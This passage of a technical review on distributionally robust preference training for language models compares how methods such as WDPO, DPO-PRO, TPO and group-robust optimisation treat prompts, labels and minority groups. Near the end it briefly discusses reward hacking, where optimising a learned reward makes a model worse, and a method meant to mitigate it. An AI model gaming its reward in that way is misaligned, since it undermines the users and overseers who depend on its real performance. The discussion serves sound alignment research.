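Text does not allow small steps. A program stores each token as an integer, and no word lies halfway between two others. Xu and colleagues therefore take the gradient at the output of the embedding layer, the first layer of the model, which looks up a vector for each token. They describe this in an appendix as a way around a technical obstacle, but it also settles which ground cost the algorithm uses. The penalty uses ordinary Euclidean length, so the working distance between two records is the Euclidean distance between their sequences of token embeddings:

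d(z, z′)² = Σ over positions t of ‖ e(t) − e′(t) ‖²

where e(t) and e′(t) are the embeddings at position t in the two records. At order 2, the ground cost is the square of this distance.

This choice also gives some changes infinite ground cost, which rules them out. The label has no embedding, so no step can reverse it, and a small step can't add or remove a token. The tokens of an answer enter the DPO loss both as context the model reads and as targets whose probability it computes, but the gradient at the embedding layer covers only their role as context. The adversary can therefore distort how the model reads an answer about the person's own wishes, but the loss still uses the probability of that same answer and still treats it as the preferred one, so no step turns an A record into a C record.

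So the working version of WDPO does not cover a population that makes the opposite choice between the same two answers, which is what most people would understand by a shift in preferences. It may still help such a population indirectly. By the chain rule, the length of the gradient is proportional to 1 − q, where q is again the model's probability for the recorded label. This factor is about 0.095 for the A record, which has a loss of 0.1, and 0.95 for the C record, which has a loss of 3. Other things being equal, a C record therefore adds about 100 times as much to the average squared gradient as an A record. Training can reduce that contribution by teaching the model to order the C record correctly, or by making the model less sensitive to wording, which would do little for the people who want C.

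The published implementation changes the penalty again. Large-scale training spreads the records over many processors, each of which handles only a few at a time, and an average over so few records is noisy. Xu and colleagues therefore drop the square root and penalise each record's squared gradient separately. They justify this by noting that √x < x when x is above 1, which makes the new penalty an upper bound on the old one. Below 1 the inequality reverses. The new penalty is five times the old one when the average squared gradient is 25, but only a fifth of it when the average is 0.04.

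The derivation above shows that the dual gives a penalty of ρ₀‖g‖² on each record when the multiplier λ is fixed at 1/(4ρ₀). Xu and colleagues report results for ρ₀ at 0.005 and 0.01, which correspond to multipliers of 50 and 25. The corresponding radius is 2ρ₀ times the square root of the average squared gradient norm, so it shrinks as the loss becomes flatter. As with KLDPO's fixed temperature, the developer no longer sets the radius directly.

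### What embedding distance treats as near

Whether this distance suits preferences depends on which texts it places close together. Xu and colleagues do not report testing this, so we have to start from the formula, which adds up the differences at each position.

Replacing "not" with "now" in "You should not leave them" reverses the advice but changes only one position. A faithful paraphrase might replace twenty tokens. If each replacement covers about the same distance, the paraphrase is √20, or about 4.5, times as far from the original as the reversal is. Adding "not" to "You should leave them" also reverses the advice, but it shifts every later token by one position, so the formula compares "leave" with "not" and "them" with "leave". Two equally drastic reversals can therefore have quite different ground costs because of how their tokens line up.

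The distance between single tokens raises a further problem. A language model learns its embeddings by predicting text, which tends to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. These words include many opposites as well as synonyms. "Stay" and "leave" fit the same sentences, as do "religious" and "secular". There is some reason to expect, then, that certain reversals of value are small changes when measured by embedding distance, though how often this happens in current models would have to be tested. The embedding layer's vectors also don't depend on context, so "duty" has the same vector whether the sentence is about parents or import taxes.

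Even where the embeddings capture meaning well, almost every small step the adversary takes leads to a vector that belongs to no token, because the vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The resulting record doesn't correspond to any text, so nobody could have written it or preferred one of its answers.

The scale of the distance is arbitrary too. In many models, a developer could double every embedding and adjust the later layers so that the model behaves exactly as before. This would halve the gradient and cut the squared penalty to a quarter. A radius that works for one model may therefore mean something different for another. Training also updates the embeddings unless the developer freezes that layer, so the ground cost can change during the run.

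The penalty can still help when users write differently from the people who supplied the prompts, because a model whose loss changes little when its input changes slightly should cope better with unusual phrasing. But it is a weak basis for claiming protection against users who want different things.

In robotics, where Wasserstein sets are more established, the ground cost often comes from physics. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose recorded actions move it 4 and 5 centimetres forward. A movement of 4.5 centimetres forward is close to the data, and one of 1 centimetre backwards is further away. They suggest default costs for eight applications, including the geometry of the environment for robustness to changed surroundings, but none for preference data. They also warn that badly chosen features can distort the distance, and that transport methods mostly add overhead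 when the ground cost captures nothing relevant to the task. In WDPO, the overhead is a second gradient computation at each step. Xu and colleagues trained only KLDPO on their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, because their computing resources were limited.

### A pseudometric in theory, a gradient in practice

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* extends the approach to another training method, REBEL. REBEL adjusts the model until the change in its relative preference between two answers matches the difference in their rewards. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, can use KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein sets. For the Wasserstein set, the paper defines d only as "a pseudometric", which is like a metric except that two different records may be at distance zero.

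If a change has zero cost, the adversary can make it to every record at once, whatever the radius. If changing A to C cost nothing, even a set with a radius of zero would contain a population in which nobody wants A and 90% want C. For labeled preference records, a pseudometric that ignored the labels would assign zero distance between a record and the same record with its label reversed. The adversary could then reverse any label, and training would have nothing left to learn from.

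It can also be useful to give some changes a ground cost of zero. A developer might want to treat two answers that give the same advice in different words as identical, leaving the whole radius for changes in the advice. The definition in DRO-REBEL permits this.

The algorithm is less flexible than the definition, which allows a general pseudometric. Like WDPO, DRO-REBEL handles its Wasserstein set by penalising the gradient, which requires a representation of text that can vary smoothly. The algorithm therefore measures distance as a length in that representation. To put paraphrases at zero distance from each other in practice, a developer would first need a representation that maps them to the same vector, which token embeddings do not do.

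## Which part of the data may change: prompts, labels or the shares of groups

A preference record comes about in steps. Somebody from one part of the population asks a question, a model writes two answers, and a label marks the better one. The probability of the record is a product with one factor for each step:

P(record) = P(group) · P(prompt | group) · P(answers | prompt, group) · P(label | answers, prompt, group)

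A robustness set can let some of these factors vary and fix the others at their values in the training data. Jian and Yang base their method, TPO, on this factorisation, which is also a good way to compare other methods.

Suppose the ten people who want duty to parents first (C) all belong to a community that makes up 2% of the sample, and half of that community wants C. The share of users who want C can then rise from 1% to 11% in two ways. The community can grow to 22% of users with its views unchanged, or it can stay at 2% while about a tenth of everybody else starts to want C. A method covers only the first case if it lets only the group shares change, and only the second if it lets only the labels change. Holding a factor fixed therefore amounts to deciding that a certain kind of value shift doesn't happen.

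### Different questions and different wishes

Suppose questions about moving away from ageing parents make up 2% of the training prompts but 12% of the prompts in one country. If people there choose among the answers as the annotators did, only the prompts have shifted, and a model that has learned to recommend following one's own wishes (A) will do well. In another country, these questions might still make up 2% of the prompts, but most people who ask them want C. The same model would then do badly on them, even though the country's prompts look exactly like the training prompts.

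The stated goal of *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* is a model that keeps its performance when the prompts change, though the paper also mentions that human preferences may drift over time. The method has two steps, and the adversary can make different changes in each.

In the second step, when the language model is trained, the adversary chooses only the prompts. The model writes its own answers, and a reward function fitted in the first step scores them. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the question about ageing parents from 2% to 12% of prompts. But the reward function is the same for every population in the set. If it scores A above C, the extra weight trains the model more strongly to give A, which works against the people who want C.

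In the first step and in the paper's robust version of DPO, the formula covers whole records, so labels can change along with prompts. The algorithm picks the worst weights within each small batch. In a batch of 64 records with a radius of 0.1, it moves all the weight of the six records with the lowest loss, and part of the weight of a seventh, to the record with the highest loss, which then counts about seven times as much as before. That record may have a high loss because its prompt is unusual or because its opinion is, and the method treats both cases the same way.

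Prompts sometimes reveal users' values. Someone who asks how to arrange care before leaving, "since looking after them is my duty", has more or less stated a preference for C, and a larger share of such prompts would give that preference more weight in training. But many people who want C will ask the same short question as everyone else, and reweighting prompts cannot distinguish them from the rest.

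### Changing only the labels

Reweighting records can change the labels only if the data contain both choices for the same pair of answers. In the example with four answers, 1,000 people responded to one question, so the adversary can shift weight from A to C. In a typical preference dataset, one annotator labels each pair once. If that annotator preferred A to C, then every reweighted population prefers A to C on that pair. KLDPO can't add the opposite choice, though it can raise the weight of similar prompts on which someone chose differently.

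DPO-PRO, the method that *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduced, varies the labels directly. It starts from an estimate q of the probability that people prefer the first answer in a pair to the second. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies a chi-squared limit:

(p − q)² / ( q(1 − q) ) ≤ ρ

So p can be at most √(ρq(1 − q)) away from q, and it must stay between 0 and 1. The adversary always moves p against the answer that the model favours. Let M be the model's reward gap between the two answers. Reversing a label changes the DPO loss by exactly the size of M, so the robust loss is

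ordinary loss + √( ρ q(1 − q) ) · |M|

as long as p doesn't reach 0 or 1. The extra term penalises confidence, and it does so most where people are evenly divided. The table shows the effect at a radius of 0.1. The last two columns give the reward gap that minimises the loss.

| Share preferring the first answer | Range the adversary can choose from | Best gap, ordinary DPO | Best gap, DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
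| 50% | 34% to 66% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 45% to 75% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 81% to 99% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 98.9% | 96% to 100% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The fourth row describes the choice between A and C if that choice follows the shares in the example. Among people choosing between the two, the share who want C can grow from 1.1% to 4.4%. On a question that divides people evenly, either side can gain 16 percentage points. The smaller a minority is in the data, the fewer points it can gain within the set, and a view that nobody expressed cannot gain any.

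This last case covers most existing data. A pair with a single label has a q of exactly 0 or 1, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. To get a more informative q, a developer can ask several annotators about each pair, query a language model repeatedly, or convert the scores of an existing reward model. If a language model supplies q, the set contains small departures from that model's estimates, and whether it includes real users' preferences depends on how accurate those estimates are. The other suggested remedy is to replace every 1 with a slightly smaller number, such as 0.95. This restores some robustness, but it gives the adversary the same range on a question that divides the public as on one where everybody agrees.

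DPO-PRO keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets only the labels change, because the developer controls how the prompts and answers arise. The prompts come from a known pool and a known model writes the answers, whereas annotators disagree, make mistakes and change their minds. An adversary that could also change the prompts and answers might put weight on very unlikely ones and slow down training on realistic data. This is a fair criticism of sets that allow such changes, but a developer can control the pool without knowing what users will ask, and drawing more prompts from the pool only improves the estimate of what the pool contains.

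The assumption is easier to defend in some applications than in others. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply DPO-PRO to a maternal health programme run by the non-profit ARMMAN. A language model designs reward functions for allocating the programme's limited resources, based on preferences that people state in ordinary language. If the programme writes these requests itself, it can predict the prompts fairly well but still be unsure which trade-off is best. The operator of a public chatbot does not have this control over prompts.

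### A budget for reversed labels

TPO also has a set for labels, and it works even with a single label per pair. The adversary may reverse any label with a probability of up to ρ. Write φ(M) = log(1 + e^(−M)) for the DPO loss when the model puts the preferred answer ahead by M. If the adversary reverses the label with probability ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε) φ(M) + ε φ(−M) = φ(M) + εM

because φ(−M) − φ(M) = M. When M is positive, the adversary gains by using the whole budget, and the loss becomes φ(M) + ρM. When M is negative, the model already has the pair in the wrong order and reversing the label would help it, so the adversary leaves the label alone.

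The slope of φ(M) + ρM is ρ − 1/(1 + e^M). It is zero where e^M = (1 − ρ)/ρ, so the best margin is

M = log( (1 − ρ) / ρ )

for any budget below one half. This is 4.6 for a budget of 0.01 and 2.9 for a budget of 0.05. Ordinary DPO has no such limit on a pair with one label, because a wider margin always lowers the loss. From one half upwards the best margin is zero, and the model is indifferent.

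The model is trained toward a confidence of 1 − ρ, or 99% or 95%, in the recorded label. Like KLDPO's weights, the budget doesn't distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement.

TPO's set, unlike that of the working version of WDPO, includes populations in which some people make the opposite choice between the same two answers. A developer can set a different budget for each group, but within a group every reversed label counts the same, whether the pair is about duty to parents or paragraph length. The adversary also reverses labels on all pairs at once, even if no real population could have the resulting preferences. Real changes in values tend to come in clusters, since a person who puts parents first on one question will probably do so on related ones. TPO lowers the model's confidence on all pairs and relies on other parts of the method to learn such patterns.

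TPO changes prompts by small steps in embedding space, with a squared-distance cost much like WDPO's. The published algorithm also limits the step for each prompt separately, so the adversary can't move a few prompts a long way and leave the rest alone. Jian and Yang's formula explicitly assigns an infinite cost to any change in the answers, so a referral to a religious adviser (D) remains outside the set.

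### Changing the shares of groups

In this literature, a group is any subset of the records that someone defines by a rule. Its members may be people who share a country or an opinion, or prompts on the same topic. A method can then let the groups' shares of the data vary while keeping everything within each group fixed.

Two papers from 2024 brought this idea to preference training. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. They fit one reward function per group and then train a single language model to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same principle to DPO, without separate reward functions:

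minimise over θ: the maximum, over all groups g, of the average loss on group g

An average over any mixture of the groups can't exceed the loss of the worst group. The robustness set is therefore every possible mixture, and there is no radius to choose. All the judgement goes into naming the groups. (The paper abbreviates its method to GRPO, which is also the name of an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm where a "group" is a batch of answers to one prompt.)

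To solve the problem, Ramesh and colleagues keep a weight for each group. At each step they draw a record, raise its group's weight according to the loss, rescale all the weights to sum to one, and update the model using the new weight. A correction for group size keeps small groups from falling behind merely because their records are drawn less often. If A, B and C were groups in the example, the loss on a C record would be multiplied by 100 and the loss on an A record by only about 1.1.

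The two methods give the model different information about the user. Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt, as a number or a description, so the model can learn to give A to one group and C to another. This removes much of the conflict between groups, but someone must supply the same information when the model is in use. MaxMin-RLHF trains one model for everybody. In its small test, 80% of the simulated users like positive film reviews and 20% like short ones, so a short positive review pleases both groups. No answer does the same for people who want A and people who want C, and the best compromise might be the neutral survey, which is neither group's favourite.

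To measure what happens without any protection, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward function on choices by two simulated groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, the function ordered 70% of one group's pairs correctly. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, which is worse than chance, while the figure for the larger group was 72%.

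TPO considers only mixtures close to the training shares. It measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, which requires a ground cost between groups. Jian and Yang set this to 1 for every pair of different groups because groups have "no natural geometry". The Wasserstein distance then equals total variation, and with a radius of 0.1 any group can gain up to ten percentage points from any other.

Setting a cost of 1 for every move between groups is a choice of distance, even though groups come with no ready-made one. If a developer recruits people who want D and makes them a group, a move from C to D counts as just as large as a move from A to D, although C and D may appeal to much the same people. Likewise, if ten percent of users moved between two neighbouring regions with nearly identical views, the new population would be as far from the data as if ten percent had moved from A to C. A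 developer who knew which groups people tend to move between could set lower costs for those moves, which Jian and Yang's general definition allows.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) argues for handling group shares separately, on the grounds that a standard Wasserstein set only perturbs records and ignores changes in group proportions. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, its combined method reached 93.7% accuracy on the worst group, and standard Wasserstein training did significantly worse at every radius tested. The objection depends on the ground cost, since the shares do change if the cost of moving from A to C is low enough. It applies to methods that only take small steps in an embedding, such as WDPO.

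The next table compares the methods by factor. Jian and Yang's comparison lists KLDPO and WDPO as covering the "overall" distribution. That label describes the theory behind the two methods better than it describes what their algorithms do.

| Method | Group shares | Prompts | Answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | vary by reweighting | vary by reweighting | vary by reweighting | vary only if the data contain both choices |
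| WDPO, as implemented | frozen | small steps in embeddings | small steps in embeddings | frozen |
| DPO-PRO | frozen | frozen | frozen | vary around an estimate |
| Group robust preference optimisation | vary freely | frozen within groups | frozen within groups | frozen within groups |
| TPO | vary within a radius | small steps in embeddings | frozen | vary within a budget |

### Who is in the group

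The choice of groups can fully determine who gets protection. The next table shows the result of applying group robust preference optimisation to the 1,000 people in the example, with the same invented losses.

| How the developer forms groups | Loss of each group | Highest loss | Share of C in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| By favourite answer | A 0.1, B 1, C 3 | 3 | 100% |
| B and C merged | A 0.1, B and C 1.18 | 1.18 | 9% |
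| Two regions with the same mix of views | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.22 | 1% |

When C is a separate group, training concentrates on its ten people. If the developer merges them with the 100 people who want B, perhaps under a label like "not focused on the individual", the merged group is still the worst off, but most of its members want a neutral survey. Suppose a change to the model lowers the loss on B from 1 to 0.5 and raises the loss on C from 3 to 5. The merged group's loss falls from 1.18 to 0.91, so training accepts the change. With separate groups, training would reject it because the worst loss would rise from 3 to 5. Group robustness adds nothing to ordinary training if the groups are two regions with identical views, and no grouping of these records protects D.

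Demographic groups are easy to explain, and a developer can often recruit people by them, but some track preferences much better than others. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank in a particular age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. A developer who grouped people only by ethnicity would miss most of that variation. People also differ in how much they like a human-sounding tone, but *HumT DumT* (2025) found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

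Grouping people by demographic can also hide disagreement within a group. Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most common answer as preferred and a random other option as rejected. The worst-served countries did better with their method than with ordinary training. But if 55% of people in a country chose one answer and 45% chose another, the records for that country contain only the view of the 55%.

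Simulated people make demographic groups look more predictive of attitudes than they are. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% among people simulated by language models. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. A group method tested on simulated annotators may therefore have an unrealistically easy task. This concern applies to the larger experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF*, where GPT-4 simulated the annotators by following a written description of each group's taste.

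Grouping by dataset or topic needs no information about people. Ramesh and colleagues suggest groups such as helpful and harmful requests, or mathematics, physics and chemistry. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts by how difficult the model currently finds them. Such grouping makes sense when the worry is that a model will neglect a subject like chemistry. For values, it has the same problem as the two regions in the table, because people who put duty to parents first are spread over many topics and remain a small minority in each.

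Clustering is meant to find the groups in the data. Chakraborty and colleagues assign each person to the reward function that best predicts that person's choices, refit each reward function to the people assigned to it, and repeat. After four rounds, every simulated user was in the right cluster. The researchers had set the number of clusters to two, which they knew was right because they had created two groups. With two clusters in the four-answer example, the ten people who want C would have to join A or B, so the algorithm would merge groups without anybody deciding that it should. The approach also needs several choices from each person, and many datasets don't record who made each choice.

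Other clusters reflect the text more than the people. For their tests, Jian and Yang divided the data into six groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and responses. A record in which A is preferred to C contains the same texts as one in which C is preferred to A, so the two may well be in the same group.

Good clusters seem to matter. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) predicted film preferences with clusters of users and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served cluster narrowed from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. The accuracy gain shrank as the researchers replaced more of the cluster labels with random ones, and disappeared once all were random. A harder problem is that nobody may know what a cluster represents, which would make it harder for people to object to being put in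 the wrong cluster than in the wrong age group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which argues for preserving minority preferences during reward learning, leaves the interpretation of its preference groups to future work.

People also belong to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes can produce 1,024 combinations, most of which would contain too few people to learn from. The algorithm in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) learns one policy that uses a person's memberships, rather than treating each combination separately. It comes with a guarantee for every named group at the same time, not just the worst-off one. The guarantee compares what a group gets with what it would get from the best single mix of answers served to all its members. The data needed grows slowly with the number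 of groups, but to reach the same error, a group with 1% of the population needs a sample ten times as large as one with 10%.

Someone still has to choose the groups beforehand. In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues used everyone together and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They report choosing these "by judgment", informed by part of the data that they had set aside. The worst-served group's own best mix would have scored about 8% higher for that group than their method did, and 28% higher than a method that ignores groups.

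Even a perfect score on this measure can leave people out. If B and C form one group and the model always gives it a neutral survey, the group gets its best single answer, but the ten people who want C never get what they want. Brodkey and colleagues account for this with a separate term for disagreement within the group. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) instead aims to reproduce the spread of preferences inside a group. For the merged group, that would mean giving the neutral survey about ten times out of eleven and the answer about duty about once, regardless of which member asked.

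## Distances between reward functions and between rankings

All the robustness sets so far contain distributions of preference records. A developer who has already fitted a reward function can instead ask how far users' real scores might lie from the fitted ones. The distance then compares preferences themselves, as scores or as rankings, and the developer again has to choose which distance to use.

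### Regret over a ball of rewards

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, build a separate set for each prompt. They list the possible answers, write the fitted scores as a vector r, and let the users' average scores s be any vector with

‖s − r‖ₚ ≤ δ, where ‖v‖ₚ = ( Σ |vᵢ|^p )^(1/p)

The budget δ is the radius, and p selects the norm, which determines how changes to several answers combine. The ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the vector of changes, and ℓ∞ counts only the largest change.

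The method starts from a Wasserstein set of distributions over reward functions, since different users score answers differently. But a model's expected reward depends only on the average scores, so the set reduces to the ball above. The order of the Wasserstein distance therefore has no effect here, though it mattered a lot for preference records. Disagreement between users has no effect either. If half the users score the person's own wishes (A) at 2 and duty to parents (C) at 0, and the other half do the reverse, the averages are the same as if everybody scored both at 1.

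Within this set the adversary maximises regret, the gap between the best answer's score and the score the model achieves on average. Write πᵢ for the probability that the model gives answer i. The worst case is then

max over i of [ rᵢ − (the model's average fitted score) + δ · bᵢ ]

where bᵢ is 1 − πᵢ for ℓ1 and 2(1 − πᵢ) for ℓ∞. Under ℓ1, the adversary spends the whole budget on raising one answer. That lifts the best achievable score by δ, but the model already gives the answer with probability πᵢ and so gains δπᵢ itself. Under ℓ∞, the adversary can also lower every other answer by δ at no extra charge, which costs the model another δ(1 − πᵢ).

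Suppose the fitted scores are 1 for A, 0.8 for the neutral survey (B) and 0 for C, and the model gives them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Its average score is 0.84. With a budget of 0.5, the bracket takes these values:

| Answer the adversary raises | No change in scores | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | **0.36** | 0.56 |
| B | −0.04 | 0.31 | **0.66** |
| C | −0.84 | −0.39 | 0.06 |

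The worst regret is 0.36 under ℓ1, from giving A too rarely, and 0.66 under ℓ∞, from giving B too rarely. So with the same scores, model and budget, the norm determines which preference the training hedges against.

Part of this comes from the size of the ball, because an ℓ∞ ball always produces the same regrets as an ℓ1 ball with twice the budget. The ℓ1 adversary would also switch from A to B once its budget passed 0.67. Changing the budget cannot make the norms in between equivalent to these two. Under ℓ2, bᵢ is the length of the vector from the model's probabilities to a policy that always gives answer i. If B's fitted score were 0.35, an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 1.7 would pick B, but an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ adversary would not pick it at any budget.

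Because of the equivalence between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, limiting regret over an ℓ1 ball also limits it for populations well outside the ball. A real change in values would raise the scores of all phrasings of the advice about duty together. Raising 100 phrasings by 0.5 each uses an ℓ1 budget of 50, so a ball with a budget of 1 excludes such a population. But training that limits regret over that ball gives the same limit for every population whose average scores have moved by up to 0.5 per answer, however many answers moved.

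### What the hedge looks like

For ℓ1, Wang and colleagues solve for the probabilities that minimise the worst regret. With a budget of 0.5, the best policy in the example gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. Under ℓ∞ with the same budget, the split is 60% to 40%. Neither policy ever gives C. Under ℓ1, C gets some probability only when the budget exceeds 1.8, nearly twice the range of fitted scores. As the budget grows without limit, the policy approaches equal probability for every possible answer, including the gibberish that makes up almost all of them.

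Optimising the worst-case score instead of the worst-case regret gives a 50–50 split between A and B at the same ℓ1 budget. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret version does at least as well for users whenever the fitted scores rank the answers correctly. This helps when the scores are merely miscalibrated, but it is less relevant to a shift in values, which may well change the ranking. For example, if users score B at 1 and A at 0.8, the 50–50 split earns 0.90 and the regret version 0.86.

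The reasons for choosing ℓ1 are practical. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so training uses only a few sampled answers per prompt. Under ℓ1, the correction for a sampled answer depends on that answer's own probability, whereas under ℓ2 it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the unsampled answers. ℓ∞ is as convenient as ℓ1 in this respect, but its worst case changes all the scores at once. Wang and colleagues also value ℓ1 because the budget is easy to interpret as the total error in the scores for a prompt. None of these reasons concerns how people's preferences change. Every ℓp norm also treats the answers as interchangeable, so raising the score of a referral to a religious adviser (D) by half a point uses as much of the budget as raising the score of a string of random letters by the same amount.

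### Different numbers for the same preferences

An ℓp ball measures raw differences between scores, which can be misleading. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of Bradley–Terry. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a term doesn't change the best policy under the usual penalty either. Multiplying all scores by a positive number also leaves the order of any two policies unchanged. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) notes that two reward functions can therefore be arbitrarily far apart in ℓ2 distance and still rank all policies the same way. Two reward functions that rank policies in opposite orders can also be arbitrarily close, for example when all their scores are tiny and have opposite signs.

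One remedy is to standardise the scores before comparing them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the best-known method, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They designed it for agents that act over many steps, where a designer can add a bonus for reaching a state and take it back on leaving without changing which behaviour is best. EPIC first removes all such bonuses. For a single reply, this amounts to removing the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two reward functions and sets

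distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

which runs from 0 for equivalent reward functions to 1 for opposite ones. This makes EPIC a pseudometric. The next table compares it with ℓ2 distance for the fitted scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, giving the three answers equal weight.

| Change to the scores | A | B | C | ℓ2 distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | 11 | 10.8 | 10 | 17.3 | 0 |
| Multiply by 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 11.5 | 0 |
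| Swap A and B | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Swap B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.76 |

The reward function that swaps A and B is the nearest by ℓ2 distance, even though it is the only one that changes the best answer. EPIC corrects the distances in the first two rows, but it still puts the swap of A and B much closer to the original than the swap of B and C, because the original scores of A and B were nearly equal.

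EPIC distance doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. This suits an agent that only maximises its reward, but scale matters for preference data. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 1 between A and C means that 73% of people prefer A, and a gap of 10 means that practically everybody does. The EPIC distance between these two populations is zero. Scale also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an objective in which the model maximises reward minus a penalty of fixed weight, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on the best policy as cutting the penalty to a tenth. A developer who built a robustness set from EPIC would have to fix the scale separately.

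The correlation also depends on how much weight each answer gets, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. Suppose users' scores for A and B stay the same but their score for C rises from 0 to 1.2, making it the favourite. With equal weights, the EPIC distance is 0.94. It falls to 0.63 if C has a weight of 1% and B has 10%, and to 0.29 if C has only 0.1%. With no weight on C, EPIC doesn't detect the change, just as the methods that reweight the data don't detect unseen answers. Gleave and colleagues recommend a coverage distribution that includes everything plausible. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC's standardised reward exactly requires access to every transition, which is feasible only in small environments. Researchers still use EPIC to score learned rewards, as in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware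 Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### What STARC guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimising one reward function when another is the true one. Skalse and colleagues object that this limit is relative to the overall size of the reward numbers. They argue that the lost reward should be compared with the range that policies can achieve, and EPIC gives no guarantee on that measure.

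Their own family of pseudometrics, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), has three steps. It removes every part of the reward that does not affect the ordering of policies, divides the rest by its size, and measures the distance between the results. For a true reward R₁ and a substitute R₂, consider any switch of policy that does not lower the score under R₂. The loss under R₁ is then at most

U · (best minus worst achievable score under R₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

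where U is a constant for the environment. A second theorem gives a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant L, so that for any two reward functions some such switch loses at least that much. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any two pseudometrics with both properties agree up to constant factors, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards.

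For robustness sets the constant factors still matter. Take two versions of STARC for a one-off choice, both of which subtract the average score and divide by the range. One then measures the largest remaining difference and the other measures ordinary length. Compare the scores of 1, 0.8 and 0 with two alternatives:

| Alternative population | Largest difference | Ordinary length |
|---|---|---|
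| Swaps the scores of A and B | 0.200 | 0.283 |
| Keeps the order but lowers B to 0.48 | 0.213 | 0.261 |

The population with a new favourite is nearer than the one with the old favourite under the first measure, but farther under the second. Under either measure, a radius between the two populations' distances would include the nearer one and exclude the other. The regret theorems apply equally to both measures.

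The choice of norm matters in experiments as well. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments and measured how well each distance correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same norms. When they kept EPIC's first step but replaced its norms with versions of ℓ∞, the correlation fell to 0.052.

### A small average error can hide a large regret

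Developers cannot compute the distance to users' true rewards, so in practice they rely on the average error on a sample of answers. Suppose the reference model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 replies, and the fitted reward function scores it 2 where users would score it 0. All other scores are correct, and the highest of them is 1. The average squared error is only 0.0004, but a model trained to maximise the fitted reward will always give the bad answer, which is worth 0 to users, instead of the best one, which is worth 1.

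Lee and colleagues derive a limit on regret from a limit on the squared error, but their argument depends on how well the data cover the answers. In the example, the data barely cover the answer the trained model ends up giving.

The same problem affects correlation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a learned reward correlates with the true one on the reference model's behaviour, but optimising the learned reward makes the model worse than the reference. In the example where C became the favourite but had a weight of only 0.1%, the old and new scores still have a correlation of 0.83.

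*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the ℓp ball with the set of all reward functions that have a given correlation r with the learned one. If the true reward is in the set, the trained model's improvement over the reference model is at least r times the learned reward it achieves, minus a penalty that grows as it moves away from the reference. Shifting a reward or rescaling it by a positive factor doesn't change its correlation with the learned one. But the correlation weights answers by how often the reference model writes them, so a change in preferences about answers it rarely writes counts as small. The set then includes that change, and the penalty protects against it mainly by keeping the trained model close to the reference, which is little use to people who wanted one of those rare answers.

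### Distances between rankings

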